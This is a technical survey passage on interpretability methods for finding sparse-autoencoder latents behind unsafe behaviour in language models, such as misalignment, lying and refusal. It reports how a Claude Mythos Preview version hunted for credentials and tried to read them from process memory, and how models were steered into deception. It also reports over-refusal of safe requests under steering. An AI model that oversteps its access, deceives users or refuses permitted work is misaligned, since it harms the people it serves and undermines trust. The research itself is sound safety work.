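Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried the method on two models. The first had become broadly misaligned after being fine-tuned on inaccurate health information. They sampled 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers from it and kept the 100 latents with the largest difference in attribution. Many of these latents had decoder directions close to those of tokens such as "fraudulent", "murdering" and "immoral". The second model sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, and they collected 148 pairs for it.

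To compare attribution with a simpler method, the researchers also took the 100 latents whose activations differed most between each misaligned model and a separate aligned one, as in OpenAI's earlier persona search. They then steered with the latents from each list, weakening them in the misaligned model and strengthening them in the aligned one, and GPT-5 graded the answers. In both case studies, more of the latents chosen by attribution changed the behaviour than of those chosen by activation difference, and the average change was larger.

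The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using gradients, because the attribution list came from graded examples of the behaviour and the activation list came from a second model. Contrasting activations on the same graded answers would have been a closer match. The result is still encouraging for someone deciding how to search, since 35 graded pairs are not hard to collect if the model misbehaves fairly often.

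One latent topped the attribution ranking in both case studies. It also had the strongest effect of any latent on either list. Strengthening it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. In web text, it is most active on long, emotional political arguments. It promotes tokens such as "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and steering with it produces aggressive, incendiary text. The researchers called it the "provocative" feature.

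It is fairly easy to see why such a latent would produce misaligned answers, but its role in validating users is more surprising. Perhaps both behaviours involve exaggeration. The latent also promotes "utterly" and "EVERYTHING", and an answer that endorses a user's mistaken belief may well be emphatic. The researchers leave the question open.

### Why activation scores cannot settle the effect of an intervention

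Guo, Li and Chen (2026) also give a general argument for using gradients. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, they prove that, in general, no score that depends only on activations and outputs for ordinary prompts determines what will happen when a researcher intervenes on a latent. Such scores include correlations, differences in means and the weights of a linear classifier.

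A version of their simplest example shows why. Suppose two latents always have the same activation, so that $x_1 = x_2$ on every prompt, and the model's output is $x_2$. The output rises by 1 whenever $x_1$ rises by 1, so the first latent looks like a perfect predictor. But changing $x_1$ alone does nothing, which the gradient shows immediately because the slope along $x_1$ is zero. More prompts of the same kind wouldn't show this, because the two activations would be equal on all of them.

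The general proof works in the same way. Let $F$ be the function from activations to output, and let $\boldsymbol{\zeta}$ be a direction in which the observed activations never differ. For any observed activation $\mathbf{x}_0$, the function

$$F_{\zeta}(\mathbf{x}) = F(\mathbf{x}) + \boldsymbol{\zeta} \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{x}_0)$$

gives exactly the same outputs as $F$ on all the observed data. But if an intervention pushes the activation partly along $\boldsymbol{\zeta}$, the two functions predict different effects, and a suitable choice of $\boldsymbol{\zeta}$ can make the difference any size and either sign.

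This proof allows for a very wide range of possible models, so activation scores might still be good guides to real ones. Guo and colleagues therefore compared predictions with the results of interventions on GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their eleven tasks covered capitals (in two formats), national languages, birthplaces, occupations, antonyms, last letters of words, patterns in a prompt, working out who received an object, addition and subtraction. None of these is a safety behaviour, and each has a short correct answer whose probability is easy to measure, which is rarely true of deception.

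In an example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. An importance score based on activations selected and ranked 39 latents for the task. Removing the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability, raising it to 0.353. Removing the 23rd raised it to 0.403, although it changed the model's activations only a quarter as much. The gradient predicted both results closely. Guo and colleagues chose the example afterwards, under a rule that required attribution to have done better, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

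The aggregate results are stronger evidence. Among single-latent ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. A linear probe, which predicts the output from a latent's activation, was right in only 17% to 35%. The probe scored below the 50% expected from random guesses about direction because it read only the last token of the prompt. When a latent was inactive there, the probe predicted no change, which the researchers counted as a miss.

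A small-scale steering test gives a fairer comparison. For 380 latents with large probe weights, the gradient always had the right sign, while the probe had the wrong sign for 21% to 50%, depending on the model. The gradient's perfect score is not very surprising, because the steering was very weak and a gradient is by definition the effect of a very small change.

Guo and colleagues also used several methods to choose groups of up to ten latents, then removed each group on new prompts. They tested 28 combinations of model and task. Removing the groups chosen by attribution had a larger effect than removing those chosen by correlation in all 28, and a larger effect than removing those chosen by difference in means in 24. On Gemma 2 2B, however, difference in means did about as well as attribution on average, so activation contrasts still seem useful for listing candidates.

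### Choosing the output and the baseline token

Attribution leaves the researcher to decide which output needs explaining, and the answer can depend heavily on this choice. Take the hidden-identity game, at a point where the model has written "I am a" and is about to lie. These invented figures show how much two latents add to the logits of different tokens:

| Latent | "Liberal" | "Fascist" | Average token | "Liberal" minus "Fascist" | "Liberal" minus average |
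|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names of parties | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Hiding a role | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The latent for hiding a role ranks first when the baseline is "Fascist", because it favours the lie over the truth. When the baseline is the average token, the latent for party names ranks first, because it helps explain why the model names a party at all. Both rankings are correct, but neither shows why the model didn't dodge the question. That would require comparing "I am a" with an evasive opening.

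The best baseline for a safety search is usually what the model would have written if it had behaved well. It helps to try two or three such alternatives, since a latent that ranks high against only one may reflect that particular word. A difference of logits is also safer than a probability because of the shape of the output function.

### When the slope is misleading

Attribution assumes that the slope stays roughly constant as the latent's activation falls to its baseline. This fails when the output is saturated. Suppose the probability of a lie is $1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is 8. One latent adds 10 to $z$, so removing it would reduce $z$ to −2 and the probability from 0.9997 to 0.119, an exact effect of 0.880. But the slope at $z = 8$ is only 0.000335, so the attribution, which is the slope times 10, is 0.003.

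Using $z$ itself as the output would solve the problem here, because its slope is 1 and the attribution would be exactly 10. Logits have this advantage over probabilities, but saturation can also occur inside the model, for example in the attention layers, where the choice of output doesn't affect it.

Integrated gradients are a more general remedy. The researcher reduces the latent's activation in steps, calculates the slope at each step and multiplies the average slope by the total change. Each step requires one backward pass. In this example, ten steps give an estimate of 0.884. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that ordinary attribution is generally quite good for SAE latents but sometimes underestimates their effects, and that integrated gradients significantly improve the estimates.

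Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, propose adding the next term of the Taylor expansion instead:

$$E_i \approx f_i\,(\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} M \cdot \mathbf{d}_i) - \tfrac{1}{2} f_i^2\,\mathbf{d}_i^{\top} H\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes. They also define a reliability score, which is the size of the new term divided by the size of the original estimate. They treat an estimate as suspect if its score is above about 0.3. In the saturated example the score is 5, so the estimate is correctly marked as suspect. The correction raises the estimate only from 0.003 to 0.020, because it still relies on information from the flat part of the curve. Zhang and Wang found one task where a single correction made the estimates worse, and they recommend splitting large changes into several steps.

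The correction reduced the error by 81% to 86% in a test on roughly 2,500 SAE latents in each of two layers of GPT-2, where the task was to work out who received an object. However, the uncorrected estimates already had a correlation above 0.999 with the exact effects, so there was little to improve. The correlation of 0.8 in Claude is a better reason for caution, since Claude is a far larger model and the questions took several steps of inference.

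Since the correction takes two backward passes per component, it saves little computation over running the model again with the latent removed. For a shortlist, exact ablation seems the better choice. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, suggest using such measurements to correct the estimates for the rest of the list. On a single prompt, the errors of many components have the same sign. The researcher measures a sample exactly, takes the median error and adds it to all the unmeasured estimates. If the sampled errors are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.06, for example, every other estimate rises by 0.02. On neurons in Gemma 2 9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same computing time on exact measurements alone. The method is untested on SAE latents. Adding the same amount to every estimate doesn't change their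 order, so it helps more with judging the size of effects than with ranking.

Correcting the estimates for individual latents doesn't account for what happens when several latents change at once. On a prompt about Italy's most widely spoken language, Guo and colleagues removed ten latents whose summed attributions predicted that the right answer would become more likely, but it became less likely. Linear estimates are also unreliable under strong steering. When Guo and colleagues pushed the activation by an amount equal to a latent's maximum, the estimate was off by more than half in 4% to 24% of cases. This rose to 39% to 74% at five times the maximum, the strength that made Claude plan to lie in the secrecy experiment.

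Tracing an output through several layers also requires a dictionary for each layer, and removing a latent in one layer can switch on latents in the next. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied SAEs that keep only the K most active latents. Removing one latent changed which latents the next layer's SAE kept in 74% to 89% of cases. Standard attribution graphs, which link latents across layers, ignore such changes. For one pair of dictionaries, recalculating which latents are kept reduced the typical error in the predicted activations from 74% of the true change to 12%. But it made predictions of the model's output less accurate on the task Li tested, so it doesn't clearly improve a search that ranks latents by their effect on the output.

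### Long answers

To trace a word in a long answer, a researcher has to decide whether the text the model has already written can receive credit. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that translates a sentence about a black dog as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help predict "noir", so an attribution that includes them gives them most of the credit. If the researcher holds them fixed and considers only the prompt, most of the credit goes to "black".

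A lie can have the same structure. Once a model has written "I have always been a loyal", the next words follow almost automatically, and the latents that contribute most may just be keeping the sentence consistent. The decision to lie probably came earlier. Dupre la Tour and Mossing avoid this problem by attributing the whole completion to latents on the prompt, but they therefore cannot find a latent that becomes active only partway through the answer.

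Long answers also dilute the signal. If a 200-token answer contains one false word, the other 199 tokens also contribute to the loss and may dominate it. Subtracting a good answer to the same prompt removes some of their contribution, but two separately sampled answers also differ in tone, structure and length. Averaging over many pairs helps only if these differences are unrelated to the behaviour. Where possible, it is better to keep an answer up to the sentence before the lie and sample several continuations from there, so that the honest and dishonest versions share as much text as possible.

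Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, go further and do without a chosen output. For each of 300 ambiguous questions, they sampled 500 different answers from Qwen3-8B. They calculated the attribution of every answer token to latents on the question and averaged these over the answer:

$$a_n[j] = \frac{1}{T_n}\sum_{t=1}^{T_n} h_j\,\frac{\partial \tilde{\ell}_{n,t}}{\partial h_j}$$

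Here $h_j$ is the activation of latent $j$, $T_n$ is the length of answer $n$, and $\tilde{\ell}_{n,t}$ is the logit of its token $t$ minus the average logit. The latents came from transcoders, which resemble SAEs but imitate a feed-forward layer rather than rebuilding its input. The researchers then grouped the answers by both meaning and attribution. Some answers with similar meanings had quite different attributions, which suggests that the model can produce the same statement in more than one way.

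For a safety search, this could reveal a group of answers that look ordinary but depend on unusual latents, even if no one had specified what was wrong with them. Cho and colleagues didn't test this. In their main comparison, their groups were tighter than those of simpler methods in 94% of settings, but their method was designed to optimise the measure used. The researcher also still has to choose the prompts, and a prompt that never brings out the behaviour will not produce a group for it.

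### Answers the model did not write, or never writes

Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend calculating attributions for completions that the model itself has sampled, and advise against using a ready-made example of deception, such as one from another model. The formula gives numbers for any text, but if the model would never have written that text, the latents didn't cause any real behaviour. The top latents may then be those that make the wording slightly less improbable.

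Sampling works well for common behaviours but requires far more samples for rare ones. Collecting 35 lies takes about 3,500 samples if a model lies in 1% of its answers to a prompt, but about 3.5 million if it lies once in 100,000 answers. A grader then has to find the lies among those millions of samples.

Strict attribution is impossible when the behaviour never appears. The latents behind it may be inactive, like latent C in the first example, and would then score zero however important they are in other circumstances. A researcher can instead write an example of the behaviour, treat it as the output, and use the gradient alone. This can find inactive latents that would make the text more likely if they were active. But the results depend on the researcher's idea of what the behaviour looks like, and among millions of latents, some will have a large gradient for unrelated reasons.

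Another option is to score each latent by its effect on the output in general. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes latents that capture patterns in the input from latents that have an understandable effect on the output, and defines a score for each property. Few latents score high on both. Steering worked two to three times better after latents with low output scores were discarded. Computing an output score requires no example of the model misbehaving, so it can identify latents that every method based on observed behaviour would miss, but it cannot show whether the model would ever use them on its own.

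## Steering with each candidate to see which ones change behaviour

Attribution only estimates a latent's effect. A researcher can measure that effect with a steering screen, strengthening or weakening each candidate in turn and grading the resulting text.

Steering with every latent in a whole dictionary would take far too much compute. Wang and colleagues had 2.1 million latents and 44 prompts, so one completion per prompt at a single strength would have required 92.4 million completions. Model diffing cut the list to 1,000 latents, which reduces the total to 44,000, and trying the best 40 at 15 strengths adds 26,400. Steering therefore has to follow a filter that needs less compute, such as a contrast or attribution, and it can't recover a latent that the filter has dropped.

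### Setting up a screen

The usual intervention adds the same vector to the activations at every token:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + sR\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the latent's decoder direction, scaled to length 1, $R$ is the typical length of an activation vector in that layer, and $s$ is the strength. A negative $s$ weakens the latent. Researchers normally steer at the layer on which they trained the SAE, because the same direction may represent something else in another layer.

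Steering at every token also changes how the model processes the prompt. A latent for danger could increase refusals by making the model represent a harmless question as dangerous, without making it more cautious about real danger. Steering only the answer tokens would help separate these effects.

Steering strengths are hard to compare across studies because researchers define them differently. Some use a fraction of the typical activation length, as in the formula, while others use a multiple of the latent's own maximum activation or fix its activation at a chosen number. The number of layers steered also matters. Anthropic steered Claude Mythos Preview at every layer at once and could use a strength of at most about 0.1 while keeping degenerate text negligible. Wang and colleagues steered only one layer and used 0.4 for their first pass.

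In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of steering strength can matter. They screened several open models for latents that increase refusals. For each dictionary, they took the 300 latents with the highest contrast scores between safety-related prompts and neutral text, then dropped any whose direction barely changed the model's output. They steered with each remaining latent at eight strengths from 0.25 to 20 while the model answered 100 prompts, and recorded the lowest strength that raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points.

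In one layer of Gemma 2 2B, 88 of 100 candidates reached that threshold: 23 at strength 2, 39 at strength 3, 25 at strength 5 and one at strength 10. Screening only at strength 2 would have found about a quarter of these 88. In a late layer of Gemma 2 9B, 46 of 100 candidates never reached the threshold.

High strengths eventually damage the text, so a screen also needs a rule for broken answers. Khan and colleagues discarded an answer if it had fewer than five tokens, repeated one token more than 15 times in a row, or if the unsteered model gave it an extremely low probability. At layer 20, this removed about 24% of the data. Discarding answers can make a result look better than it is. If a strength breaks 90 of 100 answers and five of the remaining ten are refusals, the refusal rate is 50%, but it is calculated from only ten answers. A limit on incoherence, like the 10% that Wang and colleagues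 allowed, avoids this problem.

The grader also needs checking. Khan and colleagues identified refusals by keywords, which caught only 57.5% of them and tended to miss the softer ones, so they probably overestimated how strongly many latents must be steered to produce a refusal. Keywords would work even less well for detecting deception, and the grader would have to be a model with access to the relevant facts.

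### Random latents as a baseline

Steering with almost anything can change a model's behaviour. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that steering with a random latent brought refusal rates close to zero on both safe and unsafe prompts. A search for latents that reduce refusals could therefore have wrongly selected a random one. Steering with a latent chosen for refusal increased refusals, and one Qwen model then refused 95% and 93% of the unsafe prompts in two test sets.

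Disrupting a trained behaviour is probably easier than producing a specific new one, which would fit the persona studies, where random latents almost never made a model misaligned. A random baseline is therefore most important when steering makes a behaviour disappear, but it is also useful when steering produces one. In Llama 3.1 8B, all 300 of Khan and colleagues' candidates raised refusals by ten points at some steering strength. Neither of the study's two controls involved steering with random latents, so it is unclear how many of the 300 are specifically related to refusal.

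The baseline should resemble the candidates as closely as possible. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) describes steering with the average direction of a group of refusal latents, with two controls: random groups of the same size and random directions. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic built control vectors from pairs of similar sentences unrelated to alignment, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it.

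The baseline also shows how many candidates should pass by chance. Suppose steering with any latent makes the grader mark 2% of answers as misaligned. Out of 1,000 latents with no further effect, about a dozen would still have at least four misaligned answers out of 44. Repeating the test on 44 new prompts would usually eliminate all of them, and it takes little compute because only the latents that passed need another run.

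### Latents that recognise and latents that produce

A candidate can also fail because its main role is to recognise something in the input. The input and output scores that Arad and colleagues define both start from $\ell$, the 20 tokens that the latent's decoder direction most directly promotes. For the input score, they take sentences that strongly activate the latent and collect the most activating token from each. If $T$ is this set of tokens, the score is the share of them that are also in $\ell$:

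$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strengthen the latent by a large factor. They then look at whichever token in $\ell$ the model now ranks highest. If that token has probability $p$ and rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, then

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

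The bracketed term is almost 1 for a token near the top of the ranking, so the output score is roughly the token's rise in probability.

One latent in an early layer of Gemma 2 was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was practically zero. Moderate steering had no recognisable effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in a late layer had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. It promoted the word "hair", and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

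Arad and colleagues calculated both scores for 100 random latents in each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. High input scores were typical of the first half of the model, and high output scores were typical of the last third. Latents in between tended to score low on both. The few latents that scored high on both often promoted words that follow the ones they recognise. For example, steering with a latent for "contact" made the model write "lenses".

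The researchers then steered with the latents and counted how many of the 20 promoted tokens appeared in each text. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 across all latents, and 1.1 to 1.4 across those with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing latents at random made no significant difference to the average. The improvement is partly built into the test, because the output score and the measure of success use the same 20 tokens.

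A strict cutoff on the output score could be a mistake in a safety search, because the score measures an immediate effect on one word after a neutral prompt. A latent that makes the model more likely to deceive might have no such effect, and could change only what the model does several sentences later. The low scores in the middle layers are a particular concern, since the GPT-4o dictionary that contained the toxic persona latent came from a middle layer. Using the output score to decide which latents to test first seems safer.

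### How SAE steering compares with simpler methods

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of making Gemma 2 models include a given concept in their answers. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers from the labels of SAE latents. A grading model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent, and the final score was the harmonic mean of the three. An answer that scored 2, 1 and 1 would get 1.2, while one that scored 2, 2 and 0 would get nothing. These are the averages over the four layers:

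| Method | Steering score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction learned from examples | 0.543 |
| Difference in mean activations | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.165 |
| SAE latent that best detects the concept | 0.157 |

The last two rows support the distinction between recognising a concept and producing it. Choosing the latent by how well it detected the concept raised detection AUC from 0.695 to 0.917 but didn't improve steering.

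The test put SAEs at a disadvantage because prompting needs only the text of the label, whereas steering with a latent also requires the label to describe the latent correctly. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels explain at least part of the result.

Later work has closed some of the gap. On the same benchmark, Arad and colleagues reported scores of 0.546 and 0.470 for two layers of Gemma 2 9B after removing latents with output scores below 0.1. Without this filter, their scores were 0.293 and 0.387, so it raised them by factors of 1.9 and 1.2. The original SAE scores were 0.191 and 0.140, so the filter accounts for only part of the roughly threefold improvement over them. The filter also removed concepts whose latents steer badly, while the published scores for the other methods cover every concept.

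Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, improved the labels instead. They matched latents to the tags that users attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and tuned the steering strength for each latent. On several of the sites' topics, the latents steered about as well as LoRA, though not as well as prompting. Dropping the output score from their selection made little difference. Jørgensen and Hansen were surprised that latents chosen by their activations had such clear effects. However, tags like "baseball" may be an easy case, because writing about baseball and recognising it involve much the same words, while lying and recognising a lie have less in common.

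A screen may also need to include latents below the top of a contrast ranking. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking only the latents with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to select latents for steering. Latents whose directions are close to that of a classifier for the behaviour tended to steer about as well as the top-ranked ones. One reason may be that a large dictionary often splits a concept between several latents, so each scores lower than a single latent for the whole concept would.

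More recent results still favour prompting. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RealControlBench*, tested steering on tasks closer to real use, including tool use over several turns. On all three models, prompting beat every steering method they report, both at following instructions and at succeeding in follow-up turns. They also found that a good first decision need not lead to a good outcome. When steered along a single direction by one method, Qwen3-8B was slightly better than with prompting at deciding whether to call a tool, ask for more information or decline (42.0% against 40.5%), but it succeeded less often in the follow-up (16.25% against 24.5%).

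Steering can still be useful in a safety search even if prompting controls the model better, because telling a model to lie will usually make it lie but doesn't show which latents are involved. The benchmark results do make failures harder to interpret, since a latent can fail to steer for reasons unrelated to its relevance. That applies to the labelled deception latents that mostly failed in the hidden-identity game. It also helps to steer with the difference in mean activations between deceptive and honest answers. If that changes the behaviour and none of the candidates do, the shortlist is probably missing something, or the effect needs several latents at once.

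### When strengthening and weakening both suppress an action

Anthropic's experiments on early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, show that a single test can mislead. In one coding session, a user asked the model to fix a bug and push a signed change, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it. When the user objected that it had managed before, the model searched the file system for credentials, then tried to extract them from the memory of a running process. A latent for "unsafe and risky code" was active at several points and peaked when the model suggested reading the memory.

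Anthropic then had the model continue from this transcript while steering with that latent. Weakening it suppressed the search for credentials, and the model pursued the task by ordinary means. Moderately strengthening it also suppressed the search, because the model often stopped, flagged the task as unsafe and refused. This happened at strengths well below those that damage the text. In some other settings, moderate strengthening made the bad action more common, and refusals replaced it only at higher strengths.

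Anthropic suggests that such latents represent both a forbidden action and the fact that it is bad. On this account, a little extra activation brings the action to mind, while a lot activates something like guilt and leads to refusal. The ten emotion vectors most similar to this latent were all negative and intense, with "hateful" and "disgusted" at the top. The cosine similarities were only about 0.13, so this is fairly weak evidence for the explanation, though the steering results don't depend on that explanation.

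Invented figures for a latent of this kind show how a simpler screen would go wrong:

| Strength | Searches for credentials | Refuses | Uses ordinary means |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| 0.10 | 10% | 85% | 5% |

The latent appears to promote the search when tested at 0.05 and to prevent it at 0.10. A grader that recorded only whether the model searched would also give −0.10 and 0.10 the same score, even though the model behaved differently at each. Screens should therefore include several strengths of each sign and record what the model did in place of the bad action. This is practical for a few dozen candidates but not for thousands, so a first pass at one strength will discard some latents whose effects change with strength. Wang and colleagues' first pass would have dropped a latent that caused misalignment at 0.1 and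 refusals at 0.4.

### The side effects of strengthening refusal

An older experiment on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, shows why a screen should also include tasks unrelated to the behaviour. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) looked for latents that would make the model refuse harmful requests more often. They started with one prompt asking for a manual on making Molotov cocktails, and found fewer than 100 latents that were active on at least two tokens of the model's refusal. They then fixed candidates from this group at an activation of 12 while the model answered 250 test questions, and chose the latent with the strongest and most consistent effect on refusals.

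They then ran larger tests with that latent fixed at 10 and at 12. The first two rows below use prompts from the WildGuard dataset. The third gives the average success rate of attacks that build up to a harmful request over several turns, and the last two give accuracy on general knowledge and school mathematics.

| Measure | No steering | Safety prompt | Latent at 10 | Latent at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
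| Unsafe requests refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe requests refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeed | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Steering with this latent made the model refuse more requests, both safe and unsafe, without making it any better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The gap between the refusal rates for unsafe and safe requests was 52 percentage points without steering, 50 with the latent at 10 and 28 with it at 12. So although the latent looks very successful in the first row alone, it should not be counted as a latent involved in *recognising* harm on the basis of these results.

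The loss of accuracy is more surprising, because the model never refused a benchmark question. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that refusal latents may be entangled with the model's general abilities. But fixing any latent at 12 on every token might do similar damage. Repeating the benchmarks with random latents fixed at the same value would show which explanation is better.

### What a successful screen proves

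If steering with a latent changes the behaviour much more than steering with random latents does, and the text remains coherent, then adding the latent's direction at that strength can cause the change. The latent may not be what normally causes the behaviour, because without steering the model may never activate it so strongly or on so many tokens.

The effect may also come partly from other latents. Khan and colleagues point out that if two decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, steering along one with a strength of 4 also moves the activations by 2 along the other. They found that latents with many close neighbours generally needed less strength to increase refusals. The rank correlation between neighbour density and required strength was −0.55 in the clearest case and about −0.2 in Llama. If the neighbours also promote refusal, they cause part of the measured effect.

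Looking at a latent's activations without steering can help show whether it plays a part in ordinary cases. Anthropic did this with emotion vectors, but the same check works for SAE latents. It studied destructive actions in coding sessions, such as deleting files that the user had not asked to delete. Steering towards positive emotions like "peaceful" and "relaxed" made Mythos Preview deliberate less and take more destructive actions. In unsteered transcripts, the vectors for these emotions were also more active just before a destructive action than before similar points where the model stopped to think. Such a result makes it more plausible that a latent contributes to the behaviour without steering, though its activations could still be a by-product of something else.

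Ablation in natural cases is a more direct test. The researcher collects transcripts in which the model misbehaved without steering, cuts them off just before the bad action, and has the model continue many times with and without the latent. Suppose the model lies in 40% of the unaltered continuations, and three latents give these invented results:

| Latent | Lies after ablation | Lies after strengthening |
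|---|---|---|
| A | 39% | 90% |
| B | 12% | 42% |
| C | 15% | 85% |

A steering screen that only strengthened latents would select A and C but miss B. A can produce lies, but it contributed almost nothing to these particular ones. B contributed a great deal to them, but strengthening it doesn't produce a lie, perhaps because the lie also depends on conditions that B can't supply. C is the best explanation of the three because it can produce lies when strengthened and also contributed to these ones.

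Weakening a latent by steering with a negative strength can't replace ablating it. Ablation removes only the activation that is present, so it does nothing on tokens where the latent is inactive. Negative steering subtracts the same vector at every token. Because latent activations can't fall below zero, this can push the model into states it would never reach by itself, and may therefore stop a behaviour in which the latent had no part.

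Ablating several candidates together is also useful, because a model can have several routes to the same behaviour. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* sets a group of refusal latents to zero at the point where the model determines its response. If ablating a group stops the behaviour but ablating each latent alone does not, the latents can probably substitute for one another, and screening them individually would have underrated all of them.

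## Estimating what the search missed

A search can also find nothing, which is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept or behaviour. For example, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses a dictionary of 32,768 latents to study refusal and confabulation, in which a model makes up an answer. The dictionary has several latents for the language of refusal, including apologies, hedges and official-sounding phrases, but "no confabulation marker".

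A search may find no latent for made-up answers because the model produces them in the same way as true ones and doesn't represent the difference. But the model may represent it and the dictionary may lack a latent for it, or the dictionary may have one that the search missed. A better search can't find a latent that the dictionary lacks, and the same search may still miss the latent in a better dictionary.

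### How common a concept must be to get a latent

Templeton and colleagues tested the coverage of their dictionaries with the boroughs of London. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. For each borough, they gave the model a prompt containing its name, took the five most active latents on the last token and had Claude label them. A person judged whether any label was specific to the borough. Even in the largest dictionary, they found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. The true figure may be somewhat higher, since this test would miss a latent that ranked below the top five or had a poor label.

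Whether a concept gets a latent depends largely on how often it appears in the training text. The researchers checked this with 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having a latent if its frequency was slightly below

$$p_{50} \approx \frac{1}{F_{\text{live}}}$$

where $F_{\text{live}}$ is the number of latents that are not dead. The largest dictionary has about 12 million live latents, so the threshold is roughly one mention in 12 million tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents. If the same rule holds for other models, a dictionary of 16,000 latents has an even chance of covering a concept only if it appears about once in 16,000 tokens.

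This rule is harder to apply to behaviours, because a researcher can't count instances of an AI system deceiving its user as they can count mentions of "beryllium". A language model could look for them in a sample of the training text, but the sample would have to be large. Finding none in 36 million tokens would be just enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the behaviour occurs less than once per 12 million tokens.

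A concept without its own latent can still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City. A dictionary might similarly represent a lie through latents for secrecy, false statements and an assistant speaking, in which case a search for a single deception latent would find nothing.

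Researchers can't count the concepts in a real model, but they can test SAEs on artificial data built from known directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time and some active far more often than others. They trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 latents, one for each direction. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common.

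We can't use this experiment to estimate what share of Claude's concepts a dictionary contains, because real concepts are not random directions and the results varied widely with the type of SAE. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while a closely related type recovered three out of 3,200. But the experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the rarer concepts, which are the ones a safety search is likely to need.

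Good labels don't guarantee coverage either. Korznikov and colleagues found that, on real models, SAEs with some parts held at or near random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

### How much the SAE leaves unexplained

The usual measure of reconstruction, the share of variance explained, can be very misleading. In the middle layers of many models, a few extremely large activations put most of the variance along one direction. An SAE can get a high score by rebuilding that direction and doing much worse on everything else. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that if the SAE rebuilds the dominant direction almost perfectly, then

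$$U_{\text{rest}} \approx \frac{U_{\text{total}}}{1 - w}$$

Here $w$ is the dominant direction's share of the variance, $U_{\text{total}}$ is the unexplained share of all variance, and $U_{\text{rest}}$ is the unexplained share of the variance outside that direction. If an SAE explains 99.7% of the variance, and 99% of the variance lies along one direction, the unexplained 0.3% equals 30% of the variance outside that direction.

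Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Across the models they tested, this unexplained share ranged from 12% to 33%. Their dictionaries had only four latents per activation dimension, so these results may not apply to the largest dictionaries. The discrepancy was much smaller in Gemma Scope 2, where the unexplained share outside the dominant direction was about 2.1 times the overall unexplained share.

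*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that a linear function of the original activations could predict about half of an SAE's error vector $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$, the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. A researcher could check whether the error contains information about a safety-relevant behaviour by training a classifier for that behaviour on the error alone. If the classifier works on new texts, the dictionary is leaving some of that information out.

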